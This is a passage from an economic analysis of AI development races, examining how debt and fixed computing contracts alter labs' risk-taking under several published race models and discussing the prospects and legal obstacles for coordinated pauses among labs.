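A debt due at the end would have the opposite effect. Suppose it took half of what each lab would be worth without the prize. A catastrophe would wipe out the debt too, so each lab would have less to lose, and the prize would make up two-thirds of the remaining value instead of half. Under Gan's formula, the required reduction in danger would rise from 8.3 to 10.8 points. Labs would then spend the maximum 95% on research, as they already do in his four-lab case, where the required reduction is 10.6 points.

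The usual rule that sunk costs shouldn't affect decisions fails here because the firm doesn't have to pay in every outcome. If a disaster would cancel the debt, the owners lose less in the disaster when the debt is larger. This effect depends on the firm surviving long enough to race, and on its managers thinking about the company's end this way.

### Other models of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model does not include time, and the first team to finish either builds a safe AI or causes a disaster. A team values its own safe AI at 1, another team's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

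If everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by an amount Δ, it can choose a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, without tempting the second team to overtake it by taking more risk. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI is safe with probability 0.8. If enmity rises to 0.8, the probability falls to 0.5. A large computing bill could raise enmity if a lab that lost the race would go bankrupt. This model is closer than Gan's to the claim about testing, because its teams can cut safety, whereas Gan holds safety spending constant.

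Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes how teams compete less when they discover they are far apart but may cut corners to win when they discover they are close. Published computing contracts give rivals some of this information, so the disclosures in Anthropic's filing could calm the race or intensify it.

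In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competing firms will stop developing stronger technology. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, but loses business if its rival continues. In this model, the danger comes only from development and lasts until both firms have stopped, so filling a data centre with more users of existing AI wouldn't add to the risk.

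Each firm compares how fast further progress would increase its profits with how likely that progress is to cause a disaster. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is a limit to how far competition can push the technology. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm without competitors would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competing firms would both continue to about 3.5.

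A fixed bill would raise that limit. Suppose progress adds $10 million a year to a firm's yearly profit of $100 million. Profit grows by 10% a year, so the firm continues until the yearly risk of disaster reaches about 10%. If the firm also owes $50 million a year unless a disaster occurs, its profit falls to $50 million. The same $10 million is then 20% growth, and the firm will accept twice the risk. As with the debt in Gan's model, the bill has this effect because nobody pays it after a disaster.

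The firms may go even further if there is a delay before each learns that the other has stopped. Both would like everyone to stop, but each would rather stop second, because the first to stop falls behind until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, the firms may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. A public announcement like OpenAI's in August shortens the delay, though a rival may doubt that the training has stopped.

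*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) focuses on when firms launch products, which is not the main subject of these other models. In it, two firms can either release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market but pays for only part of any harm. When the advantage of releasing first is large, both firms may release too early, even though they would make more combined profit by waiting.

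If two firms' systems have similar faults, each firm may instead wait for the other to release first, because it can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's customers. Idle take-or-pay chips would make immediate release more profitable, since serving the first customers would cost almost nothing extra, and a firm that was willing to wait might no longer be. But a firm short of chips would gain much less from going first, because it couldn't serve the customers it attracted.

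### Agreeing to slow down together

The leaders of at least two labs have said they would rather slow down together. In January 2026, Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. In September, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

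Competition law is one obstacle, because in the United States a joint promise to delay new models could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even a small risk of prosecution may deter labs from cooperating on safety, and suggests legal protections for such cooperation. Mandatory rules would avoid the problem, since the government would set the limit. In September, OpenAI called for national safety requirements based on what models can do.

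If all firms paused together, each would still have to pay for its computing, but it would lose less than if it paused alone. Customers would have no newer model to switch to, so demand for existing models should hold up better. Firms with new data centres about to open would be the most likely to resist, especially if they had counted on a stronger model to create demand for the new capacity.
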